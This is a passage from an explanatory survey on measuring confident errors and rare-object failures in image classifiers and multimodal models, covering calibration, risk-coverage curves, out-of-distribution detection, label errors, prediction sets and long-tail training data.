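The measured calibration error also depends on how researchers estimate it. *V-ECE* (2026) points out that the usual binned estimates are not guaranteed to be either upper or lower bounds on the true value. For multimodal models, the result also depends on how researchers obtain the confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares several measures, including the probability of the answer and the agreement between repeated answers. Answer probability had the lowest calibration error in 13 of 16 combinations of model and data set when the models answered without written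 reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 when they reasoned first. A multimodal model's calibration error is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher says which measure of confidence it is based on.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate at every possible threshold. In the example, the curve adds the 1,000 photographs one at a time, from the model's most confident classification to its least, and plots the error rate among those added so far against coverage. It passes through 5 per cent error at 80 per cent coverage and ends at 12 per cent at full coverage. If confidence separated right from wrong perfectly, all 120 errors would come last, and the curve would stay at zero until 88 per cent coverage.

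The area under the curve of error rate against coverage summarizes the curve as one number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that this area is the plain average of the error rates at all the coverages, of which there are 1,000 here.

Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error in first place adds 1/1 to the first error rate, 1/2 to the second, 1/3 to the third and so on, for a total of 7.5 before dividing by 1,000. An error in 500th place adds 0.7, so the error in first place counts nearly eleven times as much. With generalized risk, which always divides by all 1,000 photographs, the error in first place counts about twice as much. They compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six data sets, and on five of the sets, changing the measure substantially altered which ones ranked best.

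When a measure gives extra weight to the most confident errors, one faulty label at the top of the ranking can noticeably change the result, even though this weighting might seem right for studying confident errors. Ties cause a similar problem, since softmax confidences often round to exactly 1. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that an existing program for drawing the curve ranked tied photographs one after another, in effect at random. If 100 photographs tie at 1.00 and five are misclassified, the curve starts at 100 per cent error when one of the five comes first, and at zero otherwise. The paper's own program treats all tied photographs as a single step.

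The curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. It therefore complements calibration error, which depends on their values. Like calibration error, though, it does not reveal the problem with shiny bagels, because it does not show whether the errors that remain at 80 per cent coverage are spread evenly or all of one kind.

### Spotting unfamiliar photographs

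Another measure concerns photographs of objects outside the model's list of classes. The usual test mixes them with photographs of listed objects and checks whether the model gives them lower confidence. Suppose now that 100 of the 1,000 photographs show unlisted objects, and that 70 of these are among the 200 with confidence below 0.90. Flagging everything below 0.90 gives:

precision = unfamiliar photographs flagged / all photographs flagged = 70 / 200 = 35%

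recall = unfamiliar photographs flagged / all unfamiliar photographs = 70 / 100 = 70%

Changing the threshold changes both numbers, and plotting precision against recall gives a curve. The area under the curve is 100 per cent if every unfamiliar photograph gets lower confidence than every familiar one. If confidence is unrelated to familiarity, the area is about equal to the share of unfamiliar photographs in the test, which is 10 per cent here. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, give this chance level as 16.67 per cent for ImageNet-O, their set of unfamiliar objects, because they mix its 2,000 photographs with 10,000 familiar ones.

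Scores from tests with different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar photographs are therefore not comparable, and a good score may not carry over to everyday use. In the example, the threshold mistakenly flags 130 of the 900 familiar photographs, or 14 per cent. If only 10 photographs in 1,000 were unfamiliar, it would flag 7 of them and 143 familiar ones at the same rates. The same model's precision would fall from 35 to 5 per cent.

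The measure also does not account for whether the model labels familiar objects correctly. A bagel labelled "doughnut" with 0.95 confidence improves the score, because a bagel is a listed object and the confidence is high.

### What adversarial filtration does to a score

Confident errors may be so few in an ordinary test set that researchers cannot study them there. Adversarial filtration is a way to collect more: researchers gather many photographs and keep only those that a chosen model gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues used it for ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs of listed objects. For dragonflies, they proceeded as follows:

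1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a site where users post and label pictures of wildlife.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if any crop received the correct label, or if either version gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. This left 8,925.
3. They limited how often any one confusion between two classes could appear, which left 1,452.
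4. They selected 80 clear photographs by eye, and note that they could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

The second step in selecting photographs for ImageNet-A requires low confidence in the correct class but not high confidence in a wrong one. A photograph can meet this requirement when the model spreads its confidence over many classes, so a low score on ImageNet-A does not count confident errors. ImageNet-O, by contrast, includes only photographs that received high confidence.

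Filtering a test set to keep one model's errors lowers that model's score by design. If researchers keep only the 120 photographs that the example classifier gets wrong, it scores zero on them. A second classifier that is also 88 per cent accurate on the full set, but shares only 60 of those errors, scores 50 per cent. Someone who saw only the filtered scores would conclude that the second classifier is much better.

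ImageNet-M is a set of 68 photographs on which at least three of four chosen models make an obvious error. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), built it from the errors of one of the four, a vision transformer with 3 billion weights, so that model gets none right. Most of the older models they tested, as far back as AlexNet (2012), get between 10 and 25 right. Of the four models used to select the photographs, the one that is least accurate on the wider ImageNet test gets the most right, with 24.

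Scores from models that were not used to select the photographs are more informative. DenseNet-121, one such model, classified only about 2 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 per cent right on standard photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that different models share weaknesses.

The filtered set doesn't show how often such failures occur in use. The 80 dragonflies are 0.1 per cent of the original download, but that share reflects how long people spent choosing. The 8,925 photographs that survived the first filter are 11 per cent of the download, which is not an error rate either, because the filter deleted any photograph with even one correctly classified crop out of ten, and some of the users' labels may have been wrong.

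### Average difficulty or worst cases

In *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) argues that a test set should reflect how models perform on average. He objects that sets built from failures underestimate models, and that a model that does well on very hard photographs might still fail on easy ones. His set has 8,060 images in 36 categories, both easy and hard, selected without using a model. Ten classifiers averaged about 30 per cent accuracy on the categories it shares with ImageNet, compared with about 5 per cent on part of ImageNet-A.

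Leaving the model out of the selection removes the bias in the two-classifier example. But Borji's set doesn't represent average photographs, because he searched for odd items, such as unusual helmets, and included paintings, cartoons and computer-generated pictures. The 30 per cent is an average over the images he chose, so it is no better than ImageNet-A for estimating how often a phone app or a security camera will be wrong. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of the photographs the system receives.

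Even a random sample could hide important failures if they are rare. In the example, if shiny bagels made up 5 photographs in 1,000 instead of 50, and the classifier still got 80 per cent of them wrong, they would add only four errors. That would lower accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to overlook. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that judging classifiers on easy photographs has also masked many of their shortcomings. Vasudevan and colleagues report from work with production teams that examining failures one by one reveals problems that don't show up in overall scores.

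A random sample of photographs can be used to estimate how often a classifier fails, but it contains too few failures to examine. A filtered set provides enough failures, but it leaves out the photographs the classifier gets right, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For example, finding that a classifier fails on 80 per cent of shiny bagels requires also collecting photographs of shiny bagels that it classifies correctly.

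### When the answer key is wrong

All these measures compare the model's answers with an answer key, and people make mistakes in answer keys. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed every apparent mistake that their 3-billion-weight vision transformer made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. The model was 96.3 per cent accurate and made 676 mistakes according to a version of the key that accepts several labels where several objects are present.

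A panel of five reviewed the model's 676 apparent errors. In 298 of them (44 per cent), the panel decided that the model's answer was correct or unclear, or that the original label was wrong. For example, the model answered "bagel" for a photograph labelled "dough", which showed an unbaked bagel. That left 378 errors, though the paper's flow chart gives the two counts as 294 and 382. The panel rated about 40 per cent of the remaining errors as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the model labelled pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

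They also sorted the 378 errors by type:

- 64 per cent were confusions between similar classes.
- 14 per cent involved an object that was not on the list but resembled one that was, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster".
- 14 per cent appeared to come from the surroundings or from another misleading association.
- 8 per cent involved untypical examples of the correct class.

The review has two biases in the model's favour. The panel could see the model's answer and confidence while judging, which may have made the answer seem more plausible. The panel also looked only at apparent mistakes. If the model repeated an error in the key, its answer counted as correct and nobody checked it, so the review could raise the model's measured accuracy but not lower it. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge the second bias.

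Mistakes in the answer key probably distort counts of confident errors the most. A good model tends to be confident when it is right, so when the key is wrong and the model is right, the model's answer is likely to be counted as a confident error. Suppose the model disagrees with the key on 40 of 800 confidently labelled photographs, but the model is right on 24 of those 40. Only 16 are real errors, so the true error rate above the confidence threshold is 2 per cent rather than the measured 5 per cent.

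Tests with unfamiliar photographs have the same weakness. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random photographs from each of the common test sets for models trained on ImageNet. Objects from ImageNet's own classes appeared in 59.5 per cent of the sample from Places and 20.2 per cent of that from ImageNet-O. One photograph showed a flying fox, which is not in any ImageNet class, with oranges, which are. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a failure to notice an unfamiliar image. The older ResNet-50 wrongly answered "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success.

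Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner set, NINCO, by checking all 5,879 of its photographs themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses ImageNet-OOD, a larger human-checked set of 31,807 photographs in 637 classes.

### Many human answers instead of one

People disagree about some photographs even after the labels are corrected. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. They collected 511,400 answers, about 51 per photograph. The resulting data set, CIFAR-10H, gives the share of people who chose each class for each photograph.

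These shares help distinguish a confident error from an ambiguous picture. Suppose a model answers "dog" with 0.95 confidence for two photographs labelled "cat" in the key. If all 51 people said "cat" for the first, the model has made a confident error. If 30 said "cat" and 21 said "dog" for the second, the photograph is ambiguous, which the key's single label doesn't show, and the problem is that the model's confidence is too high.

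Researchers can score the second case by comparing the model's confidences with the human shares, using the same cross-entropy as in training:

loss = −Σ (share of people choosing class k) × ln(confidence in class k)

If the model gives "cat" the remaining 0.05, the loss on the second photograph is 1.78. The loss would be lowest, at 0.68, if the model matched the split in people's answers by giving "cat" 0.59 and "dog" 0.41.

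Peterson and colleagues also trained models on the share of people who chose each label. These models were much less confident when wrong than models trained on single labels, and only slightly less confident when right. Average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. People may not disagree as much about ordinary photographs. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because the low resolution makes people's answers vary.

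### How the question changes the score

In March 2026, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, examined both the reference labels and the form of the questions put to models. They relabelled 31,250 ImageNet photographs in 625 classes, allowing more than one label each. About 38 per cent of the photographs received several labels, and 4 per cent received none because they showed nothing on ImageNet's list. Nearly 10 per cent had valid labels that did not include the original one.

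| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal) | 37.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal) | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal) | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| EVA-02 (classifier trained on ImageNet labels) | 90.1% | 90.0% |

Kisel and colleagues conclude that faulty labels made multimodal models look worse than they are. EVA-02 gained nothing from the corrected labels, presumably because it had learned the habits of ImageNet's labellers, including some of their mistakes. Part of the multimodal models' gain comes from the scoring, which counts any answer as right on the 4 per cent of photographs with no valid label. This helps the models that disagreed most with the original labels on those photographs.

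The form of the question made an even larger difference. On a sample of 625 photographs, graded against the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6 per cent when it chose between the correct label and three random ones. It scored 90.7 per cent when the three wrong labels were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the correct one, and 74.7 per cent when it had to choose from all 1,000 classes. Random alternatives prevent most of the errors under study, because a bagel is easy to identify when the other options are a truck, a harp and a volcano.

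Open-ended questions add another source of error because researchers must match free text to a class. Kisel and colleagues used a language model to find the class name closest in meaning to each answer. Even when given the full list of classes, GPT-4o gave an answer outside it 5 per cent of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision 27 per cent. Counting those answers as wrong, rather than matching them to the nearest class, lowered LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the original labels by 9 percentage points. The experiments measure accuracy, not confidence, but any count of confident errors also depends on deciding which answers are wrong.

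### Abstention

The photo service described earlier abstains when its confidence in a label is below a threshold, and passes the photograph to a person. If the example classifier abstains below 0.90, the error rate among its answers falls from 12 to 5 per cent, because this removes the 80 errors that were already easy to find. The error rate for confidently labelled shiny bagels stays at 80 per cent.

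Raising the threshold would catch those bagels, but it would also mean checking many more correct answers. Traub and colleagues define abstention so that it can use any score, including one from outside the classifier. A separate score might catch errors that the classifier's own confidence does not.

### Prediction sets and their guarantee

A prediction set takes another approach. The system gives several labels when one is not enough, and chooses them so that the set contains the correct label with a stated probability. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, apply one method, split conformal prediction, to CLIP. It needs labelled photographs that played no part in training. With a permitted failure rate α of 10 per cent and the 1,000 photographs of the example, the steps are:

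1. For each photograph, calculate a score that is high when the model gives the correct class little confidence. A simple choice is 1 minus the confidence in the correct class.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 1,001 × 0.9, or the 901st. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new photograph, include every class whose score would be 0.80 or less, that is, every class with a confidence of at least 0.20.

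A bagel that gets 0.60 for "doughnut" and 0.35 for "bagel" receives both labels. The guarantee is:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

It holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, if the new photographs are exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that both sets come from the same source in the same way.

A bagel that gets 0.95 for "doughnut" and 0.04 for "bagel" receives a set containing only "doughnut", which is wrong. The guarantee permits this because it is an average over all photographs. In the example, 99 of the 1,000 photographs have scores above 0.80, so their sets miss the correct label. All 40 confident errors are among them, because a wrong class with at least 0.90 leaves at most 0.10 for the correct one. The sets therefore contain the correct label for 20 per cent of the 50 shiny bagels and 94 per cent of everything else, or just over 90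 per cent overall. People are also likely to trust a small set, since the method gives several labels when the model's confidence is low.

Rare objects add further difficulties. If an object is missing from the labelled photographs but common in use, the labelled photographs and those seen in use are not exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the model has no class for the object, no prediction set can contain the correct label.

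One remedy is to run the procedure separately for each class, but at a 10 per cent failure rate this requires at least nine labelled photographs per class. With eight, the threshold would be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe choice is to include that class in every prediction set. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues try to improve the sets without more labels by adjusting CLIP's scores on the labelled and new photographs together. Across 15 data sets, this made the prediction sets up to 20 per cent more efficient and improved coverage of individual classes.

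Separate sets for each class would still not protect tricky photographs. A class such as "bagel" contains both plain and confusing views, and the class can meet the guarantee on average even if the confusing views do not. Developers could calibrate on the confusing views separately, but they would first need a way to recognise such views in new photographs, and they cannot use the model's confidence to do this.

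## Rare cases: objects the model has seldom or never seen

"Rare" can mean three things, and each needs a different response from the model.

| Situation | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted object: no class fits | A *Tyrannosaurus*, for a classifier that has a "triceratops" class but none for *Tyrannosaurus* | Decline to answer |
| Rare class: a class fits, but it had few training photographs | A night snake, a small North American snake | "Night snake" |
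| Unusual variety: the class is common, but this version of it is not | A bagel dyed in rainbow stripes | "Bagel" |

The same photograph can belong in any row, depending on the model. An obscure breed of dog is an unlisted object if the classifier has classes only for fifty other breeds. It is a rare class if the classifier lists the breed but had only a dozen training photographs of it, and an unusual variety if the classifier's only class for dogs is "dog". Users of an image-text model can move a photograph from one row to another by typing a new label.

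A remedy for one kind of rare case can fail or do harm in another. Training a model to decline helps with objects that aren't on its label list, but the model may then also decline to label a rainbow bagel, when it could have answered "bagel". Extra training photographs help with a rare class, but they don't add a class that is missing from the list.

Vasudevan and colleagues found both unlisted objects and unusual varieties among the ImageNet errors they sorted by hand. Their review can't be used to judge how models handle rare classes, because most ImageNet classes have a similar number of training photographs.

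### ImageNet-O and unlisted objects

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to test whether a classifier is less confident about objects that belong to none of its classes. They started with ImageNet-22K, a collection of photographs in about 22,000 classes, and removed the 1,000 classes that most ImageNet classifiers are trained on. They ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining photographs, kept those it labelled with high confidence, and chose 2,000 clear ones by hand.

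Earlier tests used textures, photographs of places or computer-generated blobs as the unfamiliar images. These differ from ImageNet photographs in so many ways that a detector might flag them by their general look. ImageNet-O takes its photographs from ImageNet-22K, which were collected in the same way as the familiar ones, so they differ mainly in what they show.

The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, for which guessing gets about 16.7 per cent.

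| Model | Detection score on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer) | 20.9% |
| DeiT-base (larger vision transformer) | 24.8% |

The filter lowered the ResNet-50 score by design, but DenseNet-121 played no part in the selection and did no better.

These scores come from models of around 2020. Researchers still use ImageNet-O. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) lists it among the test sets for unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) tests newer transformers on it, but averages the results with those from five other sets, so it doesn't show how they do on ImageNet-O alone. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. Kisel and colleagues also found such images when they relabelled ImageNet.

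### Rarity depends on the training data

Hendrycks and colleagues advise researchers to use ImageNet-O only with models trained on the 1,000 classes, because the test becomes trivial for a model trained on ImageNet-22K. Such a model was trained on labeled examples of these objects. Whether a photograph of a *Tyrannosaurus*, or of anything else, is a rare case therefore depends on which classes the model was trained on.

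One of their experiments complicates the warning. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million photographs that overlap with ImageNet-O, and then trained it further on the usual 1,000 classes. Its detection score was 21.9 per cent, better than 16.2, but detection was still far from trivial. The likely reason is that the second round of training replaced the network's labels with a list that left out those objects. The network had been trained on *Tyrannosaurus* images but could no longer output that label, and softmax still forced a choice among the 1,000 classes.

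ImageNet-O is a poor test of rarity for models trained on web data. Models like CLIP train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, which may well include the objects in ImageNet-O, and users can add any missing label. A useful test has to start from what the model saw in training. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026), a test on bird photographs, had to leave out the specialist model BioCLIP 2 because that model's training set overlapped with 57 per cent of the test's photographs with an identifiable species. Outsiders cannot check for such overlap when developers keep their training data private.

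### Long tails in web data

In collections of web pictures, a few objects appear in a great many pictures and most appear in few, a pattern called a "long tail". Attempts to balance the collection only partly correct this. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin and colleagues, 2024) examines the statistics of MetaCLIP, an image-text model whose developers searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept at most 20,000 pictures for each. The average was about 1,200, but more than half of the searches produced fewer than 50, including the search for "poke bonnet", a traditional hat.

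Counting how often an object appears in such a collection is difficult because the pictures have captions instead of class labels. Parashar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for other names for each object and searched the captions for all of them. A second language model then removed captions in which the word meant something else, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". They acknowledge that this count misses objects that are in a picture but not in its caption. They found that CLIP's accuracy was 60 to 80 per cent on ImageNet as a whole, but below 10 per cent on more than ten classes, including the night snake. GPT-4V, OpenAI's multimodal model at the time, also failed on the night snake.

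Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, checked the pictures as well. They compiled 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 existing test sets. They searched the captions for each concept, ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, and counted a picture only if both matched. Then they compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on four collections, of between 3 million and 400 million pictures. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

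accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching training pictures)

The slope, b, is the gain in percentage points from having ten times as many pictures. The last column below shows an estimate of b for each row, which is the average of the row's three steps.

| Model and training collection | 1–10 pictures | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 3 million pictures | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 10.1 points |
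| ViT-B/32, 400 million pictures | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 6.2 points |
| ViT-L/14 (a larger model), 400 million pictures | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% | 5.9 points |

At 6 points per tenfold increase, raising accuracy on an object by 12 points takes a hundred times as many pictures of it. If the model has seen 50, it needs 5,000. The gain is not perfectly constant, though. For ViT-B/32, the first tenfold increase adds 4 points and the last adds 9.

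Common objects are also more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, and this similarity, rather than frequency itself, could explain the trend. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the trend remained, and it also appeared in a model trained entirely on computer-generated pictures.

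They then built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 image-text models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet. Udandarao and colleagues reported a drop of up to 20 points, but their full results show drops of 12 to 37 points. OpenAI's largest CLIP model in the comparison scored 75.5 per cent on ImageNet and 45.3 per cent on the rare concepts.

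Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A wormsnake looks like other small snakes, and a tropical kingbird looks like other kingbirds, so models might misidentify both even after training on many pictures of them. Eggnog is a clearer example of the effect of rarity, since few people would mistake it for another drink.

### How far frequency predicts errors

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP models with classifiers trained on a fixed list of classes. Accuracy on each ImageNet class was less correlated with the class's frequency in training for CLIP than for the fixed-list classifiers, and the correlation for CLIP shrank as the training collection grew. CLIP also showed little tendency to predict common classes more often, which typically causes fixed-list classifiers to get rare classes wrong.

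Wen and colleagues trace this largely to how CLIP learns to match pictures with captions in batches, each containing only some of the possible classes. In one of their collections, a batch of 1,024 pictures covers about 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. At each step, CLIP therefore compares a rare object with only some of the common ones, while a fixed-list classifier compares it with all of them. When they trained fixed-list classifiers on a random subset of the classes at each step, the bias towards common classes fell.

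These findings are compatible with the trend that Udandarao and colleagues report. They averaged accuracy over all the concepts in each frequency band, which gives a smooth line even if individual concepts lie far above or below it. The number of matching training pictures is a good guide to accuracy for a large group of objects, but a much poorer one for any single object. The count is also noisy when it is low. For ViT-B/32, concepts with no matching pictures had an accuracy of 47.4 per cent, slightly above those with one to ten. Udandarao and colleagues warn that their search can miss pictures, so some of the concepts with no matches were probably in the training data.

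A familiar object in unfamiliar company need not count as rare. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, collected test pictures whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. When they asked CLIP to find the picture that matched a caption, it did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. Success rose with the geometric mean of the objects' counts:

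average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n)

If one object has 10,000 training pictures and another has 100, the geometric mean is 1,000, while the plain average is 5,050. One rare object therefore lowers the geometric mean sharply, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that the under-represented objects are the bottleneck.

All of these experiments measure accuracy or retrieval, not confidence. They show that models make more errors on rare objects, but a model could make those errors with low confidence, which would make them known unknowns.

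### Birds, fish and camera traps

Lawrence and colleagues come closer to measuring confidence. They collected 31,885 iNaturalist photographs of 3,442 bird species, all with identifications that people had agreed on, and asked multimodal models to name the species in each one. They also used the models' token probabilities to compute each model's confidence in every species. They averaged the accuracy over all levels of coverage, much as the area under a risk-coverage curve averages the error rate.

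| Model | Correct species | Correct genus | Average species accuracy as unsure answers are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion weights) | 6.7% | 40.6% | 12.7% |
| BioCLIP (image-text model for living things) | 17.0% | 57.0% | 30.1% |

If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, the last column would equal the first. For GPT-5 the last column is about twice the first, so confidence helps to remove wrong answers, but on average more than three quarters of the remaining answers are still wrong. These figures depend only on how the answers rank by confidence. With 3,442 species to choose from, the top species might get a probability of only 0.2, so the results don't show how many of the errors pass a threshold like 0.90.

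The genus column suggests that a model unsure of the species could name the genus instead of declining to answer. A genus is a group of closely related species, and the model's confidence in a genus is the sum of its confidences in the member species. A model that is unsure which of the 53 species of crows and ravens a photograph shows may still be right to answer "a crow or raven". This works only if the less specific answer is on the list and useful to the person asking.

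Location also helps. Lawrence and colleagues used maps to narrow the list to species likely to occur where the photograph was taken. The average score, which measures both accuracy and specificity, rose from 57 to 88 out of 100. Much of that gain came from the maps, which almost always left only species of the correct genus.

The bird test mixes common and uncommon species, many of which look alike, so its low scores don't measure the effect of rarity alone. *FishNet++* (2025) separates frequent fish species from rare ones. The models had to match a photograph with one of 35,133 written descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL did best of the open-source models on the frequent species, but SigLIP, an image-text model, did best on the rare ones. A ranking based on common species may therefore not hold for uncommon ones. Accuracy was low throughout, at roughly a few per cent, though this was about a thousand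 times better than guessing.

High overall accuracy can hide failures on rare classes. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained a classifier on 3.7 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in North America, more than half of which belong to one class. The classifier labelled 99.4 per cent of the test pictures correctly, but they report a "catastrophic predictive breakdown" on rare classes when conditions differ greatly from those in training.

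### Offering "none of these"

The most direct remedy for unlisted objects is to add a class for anything not on the list, but Warden warned that somebody has to choose the pictures to train it on. Outlier Exposure also uses unfamiliar pictures, but it trains the network to be less confident about them instead of adding a class. Hendrycks and colleagues report that its developers could not get it to work on ImageNet at the usual image size.

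A user can let a multimodal model reject every answer offered, without retraining it, by adding that option to the question. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tests this with five-option questions in which the last option is always "None of the above". When that was the correct answer, even the strongest models chose it only about half the time. Five human annotators rejected the wrong options considerably more reliably, although they were no better than the models at recognising what was in the pictures. Poor recognition alone therefore does not explain the models' errors.

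A model that answers in free text can decline to answer without a special option for doing so, but it often doesn't. Lawrence and colleagues tested this on photographs whose species people could not determine, because the view was blocked, the picture was poor or the birds differ only in their song. The models seldom declined unless they were instructed to do so when unsure. That instruction raised Qwen2.5-VL's average rate of declining on these photographs from 15 to 67 per cent. Small changes in wording also affected how often models declined, and InternVL3's rate could plausibly range from 3 to 23 per cent for questions that meant the same thing.

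Refusing more often helps only if the model refuses the right photographs. Lawrence and colleagues also used the models' computed confidences to separate photographs with an identifiable species from those without one. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the best model scored 53. This is indirect evidence about rare objects, because these photographs were difficult for reasons other than rarity. *MMOOC* (2026) gives reason for caution about refusal tests in general. Some models do well when given only the question, perhaps because the wording reveals the answer or because they refuse readily.

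Image-text models also have trouble with catch-all labels. Lawrence and colleagues added the name of each genus to the list of species, so that CLIP could choose "crow or raven" when no single species stood out. This worked much worse than adding up CLIP's confidences for the species in each genus.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector computes a separate score from the classifier's features or outputs and flags photographs that seem unfamiliar. Its success depends heavily on how closely the new objects resemble the old ones. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares detectors on a small network, ResNet-18, trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph at random, four established detectors ranked the pair correctly this often:

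| Source of unfamiliar photographs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 92–96% |
| NINCO | 84–88% |
| SSB-hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's | 79–82% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the detectors are useful even on SSB-hard. But they are weakest where an unlisted object closely resembles a listed one, which is also where confident errors are most likely. The figures are not comparable with those for ImageNet-O, which come from a different measure and from photographs chosen to make the classifier fail.

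Hendrycks and colleagues tested two alternatives to softmax confidence on ImageNet-O, and both did worse. The network's highest raw score did slightly worse across more than ten models. A network trained with an extra output meant to represent its confidence had a detection score of 14.3 per cent, about 2 points below plain softmax.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures are built in because detectors don't measure unfamiliarity itself. Many measure how uncertain the classifier is, but a classifier can be confident about an object it has never seen. Suppose a bagel photographed from the side gets 0.55 for "bagel" and 0.45 for "doughnut", while a *Tyrannosaurus*, which was not in the training data, gets 0.97 for "triceratops". Any confidence threshold low enough to accept the bagel also accepts the *Tyrannosaurus*.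 Other detectors measure how far a photograph's features lie from those of the training photographs. Li and colleagues object that this doesn't measure unfamiliarity either, because a rainbow bagel might lie far from other bagels, and a *Tyrannosaurus* close to a triceratops.

They report that larger models, more data and training on unfamiliar pictures don't remove the mismatch. Their argument is strongest against the idea that a detector could be perfect. A detector could still be useful as a warning, and the iNaturalist figures suggest that one could catch many unlisted objects of a clearly different kind.

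A detector also doesn't help the model name the object. If it flags a night snake or a rainbow bagel, a person can check the photograph, but tests of detectors normally count such a flag as a false alarm, because the object's class is on the list.

### Retrieval and more data

One easy way to improve recognition of rare classes and unusual varieties is to change the label. Parashar and colleagues found that "ATM" appears in web captions ten times as often as "cash machine", the ImageNet name. Their first method replaces every class name with its most common synonym. Some objects that seem rare are therefore rare only under the name used in the test, and the training data contains many pictures of them.

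Their second method uses retrieval. For each class, they searched the captions of the original training collection for all the class's synonyms and took the 500 best-matching pictures. They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features for these pictures and added its scores to the model's own. The table shows average accuracy over nine test sets, where "rare" means the least frequent fifth of the classes in each.

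| Method | Common classes | Rare classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original class names | 65.7% | 52.5% | 13.2 points |
| Most common synonyms | 67.8% | 56.9% | 10.9 points |
| Retrieval | 72.5% | 56.0% | 16.5 points |

Both methods help with rare classes, but retrieval widens the gap by helping common classes more, perhaps because rare classes don't have 500 good pictures to retrieve. When Parashar and colleagues used a model trained on about 2 billion pictures, retrieval raised accuracy on rare classes by 5.2 points instead of 3.5, although common classes still gained more. Both methods require the developer to know the class in advance, so they can't help with an object that nobody thought to list.

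More training data also helps. Udandarao and colleagues reported that training ViT-B/32 on 2 billion pictures instead of 400 million raised its accuracy by 6.3 points on ImageNet and 8.9 on "Let It Wag!". The largest model trained on the same 2 billion pictures scored another 13.5 points higher on ImageNet and 21.8 higher on "Let It Wag!". Its accuracy on the rare concepts was still only 63.5 per cent, about 17 points lower than on ImageNet.

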